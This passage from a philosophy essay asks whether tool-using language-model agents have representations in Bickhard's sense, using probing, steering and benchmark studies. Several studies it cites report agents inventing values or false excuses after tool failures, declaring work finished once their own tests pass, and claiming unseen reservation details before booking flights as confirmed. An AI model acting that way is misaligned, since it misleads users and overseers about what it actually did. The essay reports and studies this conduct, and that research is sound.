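Other probes concern success. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, decoded whether a task required a tool, with AUCs from 0.89 to 0.96 in six models. This means predicting whether the model could manage without a tool, and the result may again depend on task difficulty. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, defined need separately for each model, counting a tool as necessary if the model failed at least one of ten attempts without it. Need defined this way was often decodable for arithmetic but less so for factual questions.

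The highest figure, an AUC of 0.989, comes from *Goal-Drift Probes*, in which a probe predicted failure at ALFWorld's household tasks three steps ahead. The probe still predicted failure when the researchers removed information about how many steps the agent had taken, and it also worked on new types of task. But neither check compares successful and failed runs of the same task, so much of the probe's performance could still come from detecting which tasks are difficult.

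An expectation of success is closer to what Bickhard has in mind, but it is very coarse. Like the values MuZero predicts, it covers how well things will go but not what will happen.

Evidence about the environment's response is thinner. Silva and colleagues' probes come close to providing it, since whether a program passes its tests is a fact outside the network. But the researchers labelled the programs using the benchmark's tests, and the agent may never see those results. To find out whether the activity anticipates a report, researchers could give the agent a faulty testing tool and tell it that the tool reports "failed" for correct programs. For a correct program, activity that anticipates the report should then predict "failed", while activity that tracks the program's correctness should still indicate that it is correct.

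The experiment in *Causal Retention in Interactive Agents* (2026) fits better. A model read a record of what several actions had done to a simulated environment, then a question about whether an action affected a target directly or after a delay. The actions and states had new, meaningless names each time, so a probe couldn't rely on familiar words. The probe still found substantial information about the actions' effects in the model's last layer. This resembles a conditional indication, but the model was answering a question about a record, not preparing for the result of its own action.

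### Changing the activity

If an agent uses an anticipation to choose an action, changing the anticipation should change the choice. Researchers can test this by steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the model's hidden state while it runs. They can also silence particular neurons by setting their activity to zero.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) steered a model as it chose moves in a grid world. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) identified "value neurons", whose activity predicts whether the model will solve a problem, and silenced the top 1 percent of them in one layer.

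| Study | What the researchers changed | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Which tool to call | Switched to the chosen tool in 56–78% of pairs | Random directions switched at most 3 of 210 pairs |
| Esakkiraja and colleagues | Whether to call a tool | Reversed 11–79% of decisions at the strongest settings | An unrelated direction reversed none |
| Okcu and colleagues | Which way to move | Produced the chosen move in 3.6% of cases | A random direction did the same |
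| Xu and colleagues | Expected success | Accuracy in mathematics fell from 75.2% to 37.0% | Silencing random neurons left it at 77.0% |

The first two results are good evidence that activity before a tool call helps determine the call. In one of Esakkiraja and colleagues' examples, a user asks a model to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool sets the volume. Normally the model explains that it can't play the song. After steering, it reasons that it should set the volume to 100, and does so. Steering changed what the model was going to do, but there is no sign that it changed what the model expected the volume control to do.

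Okcu and colleagues were much more successful at changing the model's move by editing its written reasoning than by editing its hidden states. They inserted a sentence saying that the model's second-choice move was correct. If the model had given the move it would otherwise have made a probability below 0.7, it always switched to the suggested one. Even at 0.95 or above, it switched 62.5 percent of the time. The edits to the hidden states may have missed the activity that controls the move.

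Silencing the value neurons hardly affected the recall of facts, so the damage was fairly specific to reasoning. But a large drop in accuracy shows only that the model needed those neurons for something, not that it would have chosen differently if it had expected a different result. Xu and colleagues also treat the evidence as preliminary.

There is also evidence that models fail to use information that probes can read. Okcu and colleagues describe three cases in which a model correctly reported that a wall blocked a move and still chose that move. In Cheng and colleagues' models, the direction that indicated a need for a tool was nearly perpendicular to the direction that indicated a tool call, just before the model responded. Most mismatches between need and action arose in the step from recognizing the need to acting on it. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026),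 hidden states predicted errors in a model's reasoning, but four kinds of intervention failed to put those signals to use.

Sun and colleagues got around this with software that reads the probe and starts the model's reply with a sentence stating whether the model needs a tool. This cut tool calls by 48 percent and accuracy by 1.7 percent. However, the probe and the added sentence do part of what Bickhard's theory requires the system to do for itself.

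None of these experiments tested how a model acts after its expectation of what a tool will return is changed. Such a test would give the most direct evidence on whether an agent's anticipations guide its actions.

### Signals of surprise

The network seems to keep a version of the token's probability, which the software discards. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found internal activity that tracks how improbable the latest token was according to the model's previous prediction. Changing this activity changed how uncertain the model was about the next token.

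They also found that models trained as assistants settle on a topic for an open-ended reply before writing the first word. If somebody else begins the reply on a different topic, the model becomes more uncertain. This surprise concerns the model's own output rather than how the world responds to its actions. The same mechanism may respond to tool results, but surprise at a token is an unreliable sign of error, as the earlier example of a random code showed.

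*Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses* (2026) describes the opposite problem, in which a short error message stood out as improbable given the tool's usual format, but a complete record with inconsistent contents did not. An agent that relied on this kind of surprise would notice a crashed search but miss a wrong price in a complete record.

A more relevant signal appears in Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*. They gave Llama 3 70B simple reinforcement-learning problems as text and found activity that closely matched temporal-difference errors. In standard notation, this error is

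δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where r is the reward received, V(s) is the reward the system expected from its earlier state, V(s′) is what it expects from the new one, and γ reduces the weight of later rewards. If the model expected 0.8, receives nothing and expects nothing further, the error is −0.8. By changing this activity, Demircan and colleagues confirmed that the model uses it in computing its errors and the values of its actions.

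This is the closest match here to a violated expectation about the environment, because it compares an expected reward with the actual one and affects later calculations. It still registers only that things went worse than expected, so a locked door and an empty room could produce the same error. (Registering a surprise also doesn't guarantee a sensible response, since agents often ignore unexpected information that would help them, as Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) found in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*.)

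### Separating an intention from a prediction

An agent that edits a program to make its tests pass usually also expects them to pass. Internal activity that correlates with passing tests could therefore reflect either the agent's goal or its prediction. An experiment could separate the two by giving an agent a goal it expects not to reach, like a student who intends to pass an exam but expects to fail.

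Suppose an agent has two tools with invented names, "dax" and "wug", and reads a record in which dax nearly always returned "blue" and wug nearly always returned "green". The researchers swap the names and colors at random between runs so that the probe they train can't rely on the words or the difficulty of the task. They train it to identify the coming color, using runs in which the agent has no reason to prefer either one. Then they ask the agent to aim for blue but allow it to use only wug. Just before the result arrives, the probe should output green if it has found the agent's prediction, or blue if it has found the agent's goal.

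The next stage would test whether the agent uses the prediction. The agent could choose either tool, and the researchers would edit its activity so that it expects blue from wug as well as from dax. For comparison, they would make a different edit that only inclines it to call wug.

| Color the agent is aiming for | Edit makes it expect blue from wug | Edit inclines it to call wug |
|---|---|---|
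| Blue | Calls wug more often | Calls wug more often |
| Green | Calls wug less often | Calls wug more often |

The two edits have the same effect when the agent's goal is blue, so only the runs where its goal is green can distinguish them. The effect of an altered prediction on the choice should depend on the goal, while an altered intention should push the agent toward wug with either goal.

The same setup could test for error detection. The agent would read the same text in every run, including Wug's result, "green", but in half the runs researchers would first edit the agent's activity so that it expects blue. If it rechecks the record more often in those runs, it must be responding to the mismatch and not just to the word "green". A negative result would be harder to interpret, because the edit might have missed the relevant activity.

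## Whether tool-using agents meet the interactivist conditions

A coding agent has to repair a program that fails one of its 242 tests, which checks how the program reads dates. The agent changes what the date-reading function returns, expects all the tests to pass, and runs them. The original test now passes, but a test that used to pass fails. The agent searches the code and finds three other places that use the function. It undoes its change, gives the function a default value instead and runs the tests again. This time all 242 pass. (Ge, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *ANTE*, use a similar example to explain why agents should forecast the results of their edits.)

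The agent could have changed course without expecting anything, because the word "failed" is enough to send it back to the code. So although it seems to have had an expectation and found it violated, its behavior doesn't show that it did. *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (2026) describes coding agents as looping through running the program, seeing a failure and fixing it. In one of its examples, three agents all repaired the tests that failed, but none of them updated an outdated test that hadn't failed.

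Researchers could separate the two explanations by making failure the expected result. Some programmers write a test before the code it covers and run it to make sure it fails. If it passes, something is wrong with the test. An agent that carries on after the expected failure but inspects the test after an unexpected pass is responding to the mismatch between expected and actual results, not to the word "failed".

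### Whether agents notice unexpected results

Interactivism requires that a system can sometimes detect its own errors. Several researchers have tested agents for this ability indirectly, by giving them results that should differ from what they anticipated.

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, ran six models on 24 tasks with simulated tools, such as a file system and a travel-booking service, for 1,920 runs in total. In most runs, he replaced one tool result with either an error message or a wrong value that looked normal, such as a number off by 20 to 60 percent or a list with an item missing. Another model, which wasn't told what had happened, judged from the agent's next message whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

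In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) introduced faults into 2,100 runs of four models and compared the final answers with the correct ones. In one example, an agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported total revenue of $32,000 when the correct figure was $48,750. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi (2026) wrote 1,024 questions that forced a model to call a tool, and made sure the tool returned nothing usable.

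| Study | What the study counted | Tool reported an error | Tool returned a faulty result without an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | Agent treated the result as a problem | 91.3% | 58.8% |
| Kaynar and colleagues | Run ended in a confident wrong answer | 15.3% (permission denied) | 38.3% (partial data) |
| Sethi | Model made up a value or a false excuse | 0.0% | 45.3% |

An agent can react to an error message without expecting anything. Reactions to the wrong values in Kraishan's study are better evidence of expectations, because an agent has to compare a value with something else to notice that it is wrong. It might notice that a fuel level exceeds the size of the tank, or that a list is shorter than it was a moment ago. Agents treated 58.8 percent of the wrong values as a problem, compared with 26.8 percent of results when nothing was wrong. This suggests that they often make such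 comparisons, though they still missed about two in five of the wrong values.

Changing course turned out to be poor evidence of noticing. Three of Kraishan's models were reasoning models, which deliberate before they answer. Compared with the ordinary models from the same families, they noticed problems 9.3 percentage points less often but were 10.4 points more likely to change their next action. (Deliberation isn't always a handicap. When Kaynar and colleagues removed the agents' written reasoning, confident wrong answers became 8.3 points more common.)

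Kraishan also told two of the models to check briefly, after every tool call, whether the result was what they expected, but this made no measurable difference. Sethi instead required the model to write "OK" or "FAILED" for the retrieval before answering, and the share of dishonest answers fell from 14.1 to 0.9 percent. The models could evidently detect that the result was unusable, but often didn't use that information until they had to write it down.

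Agents can also fail to use helpful information they didn't expect. Engländer and colleagues planted complete solutions where agents would come across them. In one set of tasks, the model gpt-oss-120b saw a help page offering the solution in 97.5 percent of runs, but asked for it in only 0.5 percent of runs. Agents that ignored a solution usually didn't mention it in their reasoning, and none of them rejected it as a possible trap. Engländer and colleagues suspect that training is partly responsible, because agents learn from examples in which tool results always fit the expert's plan.

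Most of the models in these experiments are small or no longer current. Two coding studies included stronger ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FeatureArc*, asked ten agents to build 73 software features in stages and checked each stage with hidden tests. In 94.9 percent of the stages that followed a failed one, the agent never noticed the earlier error. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten agents chains of 20 requests and found that agents declared a request done once their own tests passed. When asked whether a finished piece of code was correct, models were right 53 percent of the time.

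These figures are weaker evidence against the agents than they seem, because a hidden test produces no result for an agent to notice. As with the frog that never flicks its tongue at the fly behind the glass, the agents' expectation is false, but nothing happens to falsify it. When Cuadron and Gupta told agents each time verification failed, and allowed one repair, the share of completed chains rose from 51 to 59 percent.

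A system only has to detect its errors *sometimes*, so the agents that caught wrong values without an error message probably meet this requirement. It is unclear whether the errors were the agents' own, because all these studies record how agents react to results they should not have expected, but not what they did expect.

### Forecasts that execution can settle

Ge and colleagues recorded the expectation as well. They trained coding agents to write, before each action, whether the check it runs will pass or fail and whether they trust that forecast. Running the check then shows whether the forecast was right. During training, the accuracy of their largest model's forecasts rose from 44 to 69 percent. This is a modest success, since always forecasting the more common of the two results would be right at least half the time. The trained agent solved 57.2 percent of a standard set of software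 problems, compared with 51.0 percent for an agent that had similar training without forecasts.

The second of Bickhard's five requirements is that the content can affect what the system does. The probes that Silva and colleagues used can't show this. Ge and colleagues' agent looks more promising because it writes its forecast before the tool call. However, it writes its reasoning first, and may have already chosen the action by the time it writes the forecast.

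In a further version, if the agent forecasts a failure or doesn't trust its forecast, software has it propose three alternatives and runs the option with the best forecast. The forecasts therefore select actions, if we count the software as part of the agent. This raised success by another 0.6 to 2.4 percentage points, depending on model size. In the date-reading example, such an agent might forecast that changing the function's output would break other code, and choose the default value without making the mistake.

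The agent must also be able to compare the content with what it represents. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) explains that a tool failure reaches the model only as text in the conversation history. A written forecast is text in the same history, so the network could compare the two. The ordinary loop doesn't require it to, and how often it does is unknown. Ge and colleagues used a separate program to make the comparison during training.

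Engineers can add a monitor that checks the results of an agent's tool calls as it runs. The system in *Outcome Monitors* (2026) learns from normal runs how a tool's results relate to the calls that produce them. It alerts the agent when a result breaks the pattern, and the agent decides what to do. But the monitor compares the result with what usually happens, not with what this agent expected. If the coding agent expected a different result and got an ordinary, valid one, the monitor would not alert it to its mistake.

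The fourth requirement, that content be internally related to the representation, is harder to apply. A written "PASS" gets its meaning, that the tests will pass, from how English speakers use the word. If only an outside program compares the word with the result, the relation is external, as in Morse code. For the relation to be internal, the agent must be ready for one kind of report and unready for another, so that reading "failed" affects it differently after a forecast of "PASS" than after a forecast of "FAIL". That readiness would determine what makes the expectation false, without anyone assigning a meaning to the word. Researchers have not yet shown that coding agents are ready in this way.

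Bickhard's last requirement is that representation can emerge from things that are not representations. A network starts from such things, because its initial weights are random numbers that represent nothing. Learning from text that already had meaning for people does not disqualify it, since children also learn from what people tell them. The requirement rules out only an account in which the agent's expectations have no content beyond what readers give to its words. Whether the agent meets it therefore depends mostly on whether it has the readiness just described.

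### Anticipation and life

Fixing the bug doesn't help keep the coding agent in existence. If anything, success shortens its run, because the loop ends when the agent reports that it has finished. People supply the electricity, replace the hardware and decide when to start the next run. The agent therefore doesn't meet the self-maintenance condition, even if we apply the condition to the whole system rather than to each interaction.

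Some philosophers consider this decisive. Barandiaran and Almendros call ChatGPT a "library-that-talks", which can take part in purposeful tasks without having purposes of its own. Bishop and Nasuto (2026) give a fuller argument in *From Maps to Metabolism*, although their subject is consciousness rather than representation as such.

They draw on the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who held that living things are closed to efficient causation, meaning roughly that an organism produces whatever makes things happen in it, such as its enzymes. Rosen's former student Aloisius Louie pointed out that a system can anticipate without being alive. An economy or an AI system may contain a model of the future and act on it, but outsiders build and maintain that model, whereas an organism makes and repairs its own. Louie also proved that closure is all or nothing, so adding parts to a machine doesn't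 bring it closer to life.

Bishop and Nasuto combine this with Bickhard's account of norms. Applied to the coding agent, their argument would run as follows:

1. A representation is correct if acting on it helps to maintain the system, and incorrect if it doesn't.
2. This standard belongs to a system only if the system produces and maintains itself.
3. People produce and maintain the coding agent.
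4. So none of the agent's expectations is correct or incorrect for the agent.

The first premise makes truth depend on survival, which gave the wrong result for the frog whose missed flick carried it away from a snake. The argument doesn't need this premise if self-maintenance only determines which systems can represent. The argument then depends on the second premise, which Louie's proof doesn't support. The proof concerns which systems are alive, and it doesn't show that only living systems can be wrong.

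Closure is also a stricter condition than Bickhard's. He treats self-maintenance as a matter of degree and finds some in a candle flame, which has no closure. Strict closure may exclude some people. Patients with Gaucher disease lack enough of a working enzyme, and many receive infusions of a manufactured one, but they still represent things. Bishop and Nasuto could answer that the rest of the patient's metabolism is closed, but then someone has to decide which parts must be closed.

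### Anticipation without a stake

Suppose two copies of the coding agent read the same report, in which one test has failed. One copy expected this failure and moves on to the next step of its plan. The other expected a pass and rechecks its edit. They behave differently because they expected different results, and the second copy was wrong about the test whether or not anything depended on it. This is the strongest argument for saying that any system that meets the anticipation condition has representations, even if, like the agent, it isn't alive and has nothing at stake. Anyone who accepts this view must also accept that a furnace controller has representations.

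Bishop and Nasuto would object that what a machine computes depends on who is describing it. Their example is an electronic gate that outputs 5 volts only when both inputs are at 5 volts. The gate computes "and" if 5 volts means "true", but "or" if 0 volts means "true". So perhaps the agent expects a pass only under one description of its circuits.

But relabeling the voltages doesn't change which report sends the agent back to its edit. Bishop and Nasuto discuss a similar reply by Kanai, who says that a mechanism, unlike a map, doesn't need a mapmaker. They answer that picking out the right kind of mechanism still means grouping different physical systems under an abstract type. That is true, but "closed to efficient causation" also groups frogs, oak trees and bacteria under one abstract type, so if the argument worked against anticipation, it would also work against metabolism.

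### Norms from training

On a third view, error does need a norm, but training supplies it. Training keeps what worked, as natural selection does in Millikan's theory. Ge and colleagues' procedure made accurate forecasts more likely and inaccurate ones less likely, so the agent forecasts as it does because earlier forecasts matched the results. On this view, a forecast that doesn't match the result has failed at what training selected it to do, even though the agent's survival never depended on the forecast.

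Engineers chose the training, but that does not by itself make this standard theirs. Breeders selected sheepdogs for herding, and we do not attribute a sheepdog's expectations about sheep to the breeder. A defender of self-maintenance will reply that the dog has a standard of its own anyway, because it is alive.

In a related view, the philosopher Marcin Miłkowski bases computational functions on natural selection. Bishop and Nasuto reply that selection favors a mechanism for what it does, and doesn't determine which computation it performs. But they allow that selection can give a mechanism a function without an outside interpreter. That is most of what this position needs, because it claims that forecasts have a function, not that they perform one particular computation.

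A bigger problem is that training may not have selected for accurate anticipation. Many coding agents are rewarded for passing tests, not for predicting whether they will pass. If such an agent expects its edit to work, that expectation may be a side effect of training with no function of its own. An agent might also learn to write confident forecasts because people prefer them, and then even a false forecast would fully serve its function. So the position gives a clear answer for Ge and colleagues' agent, but not for the ordinary agent in the date-reading example.

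### Four hard cases

The table shows whether each position would grant representation in four cases that are harder to judge than the ordinary coding agent.

| Case | Self-maintenance is required | Anticipation is enough | Training supplies the norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent whose running time depends on success | No if closure is required, perhaps on Bickhard's looser condition | Yes, if it can find its expectations violated | Yes, if training selected accurate expectations |
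| Robot that must recharge | Same answer, with a stronger case for the robot | Yes, if it checks that charging has started | Yes, if training selected accurate expectations |
| Model that writes "I expected" without a guiding prediction | No | No | Not on the strength of the sentence |
| Agent reading about a distant star | No | Yes, but perhaps only about other pages | Perhaps, through the history of the words |

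Suppose a company gives an agent another hour of computing time for each task it completes, and deletes it after three failures. The agent's successes then help it persist, which is how Bickhard defines serving a function. Bishop and Nasuto would say nothing important has changed, because the agent still doesn't make or repair any of its own parts.

The case is awkward for anyone who thinks the arrangement gives the agent representations. If the company cancels the arrangement one night without telling the agent, nothing inside the agent changes. It has the same expectations the next morning and reacts to the same surprises, but by this standard it has stopped representing. Bickhard objects that norms based on ancestry make no difference to what happens now, and a similar objection applies to this norm, because it makes no difference to how the agent works. He could reply that the arrangement,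 unlike the agent's ancestry, at least affects what will happen to the agent later.

A recharging robot is more directly connected to its own upkeep than the agent in the last case. It expects current to flow when it docks, and tries another dock if none does. The electricity itself keeps the robot running, whereas the agent gets its extra hour only because people decide to grant it. This difference can't matter much, though, because a baby also depends on what other people decide. The robot switches between working and recharging much as the bacterium switches between swimming and tumbling, so it comes fairly close to Bickhard's looser condition.

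Bishop and Nasuto call such a machine a tin-can robot. Its makers produced its parts and gave it a reason to seek the dock, while an animal's hunger comes from a body that produces and sustains itself. Their stricter standard excludes the robot however well it keeps its battery charged. If anticipation is enough for representation, the battery is irrelevant, because the robot's expectation about the current can be false in the same way as an expectation about a door.

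After reading that a test has failed, a model may write "I expected all the tests to pass" simply because programmers often write that. If nothing in the model was ready for a pass before the report arrived, the failure violated no expectation. The sentence would not count as evidence of an expectation under any of the three positions. If training rewarded explanations that people find convincing, the sentence's function would be to convince people rather than to report an expectation.

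The sentence can still affect what the agent does next. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that claimed to see a page of reservation details without taking the snapshot it needed to do so. It then entered two flights in the user's calendar as confirmed. The unsupported claim was part of the text from which the model continued. An invented "I expected" could likewise make an agent recheck its edit. It would then start to work as an expectation about later tests, although it wasn't one when the first tests ran.

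In the last case, an agent reads a web page that gives a star's distance. It expects another catalog to give about the same figure, and it searches further if the catalog doesn't. This meets the anticipation condition, but the expectation is about what a catalog contains rather than about the star. If both sources copied the same mistake, the agent's expectation would be met even though the distance was wrong. The historian who reads about Caesar raises a similar difficulty.

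If the agent controlled a telescope, it could test the published distance as an astronomer would. So on the anticipation view, an agent isn't limited to representing text, but what it can represent depends on its tools.

A follower of Millikan might say that even the agent without a telescope has thoughts about the star, because words such as "star" have functions that come from how people have used them. Those functions would explain why the agent's *sentence* is about a star, but it is less clear that they give the agent any expectation about one, since training probably rewarded it for matching catalogs rather than for matching the sky itself.

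### Where the positions part

Researchers can test whether a coding agent expects one result and reacts when it gets a different one, but the same kind of test can't show whether an agent must have something at stake for its expectations to be false. If a false expectation is just one that doesn't match how an interaction goes, then expecting a particular result is enough for the agent to be wrong. If falsity is a kind of failure, the agent also needs a standard to fall short of, and the source of that standard has to be explained.

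The self-maintenance and training criteria give different answers because the first concerns what a system does now and the second concerns its history. Suppose that a second agent ran on a file of random numbers that, like the lion that assembled by chance, happened to match the weights of Ge and colleagues' agent exactly. If representation depends on training, only the original agent could represent. If it depends on self-maintenance, neither agent represents. If it depends on anticipation, either both represent or neither does.

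All three positions also depend on what counts as the system. The network and the software around it together compare the network's forecast with the result, but the network alone may never do so. If we include the company that runs the agent, the whole system keeps itself going, partly through the agent's repairs. But the standard of success then belongs to the company, just as a soldier termite's standard would belong to its colony.
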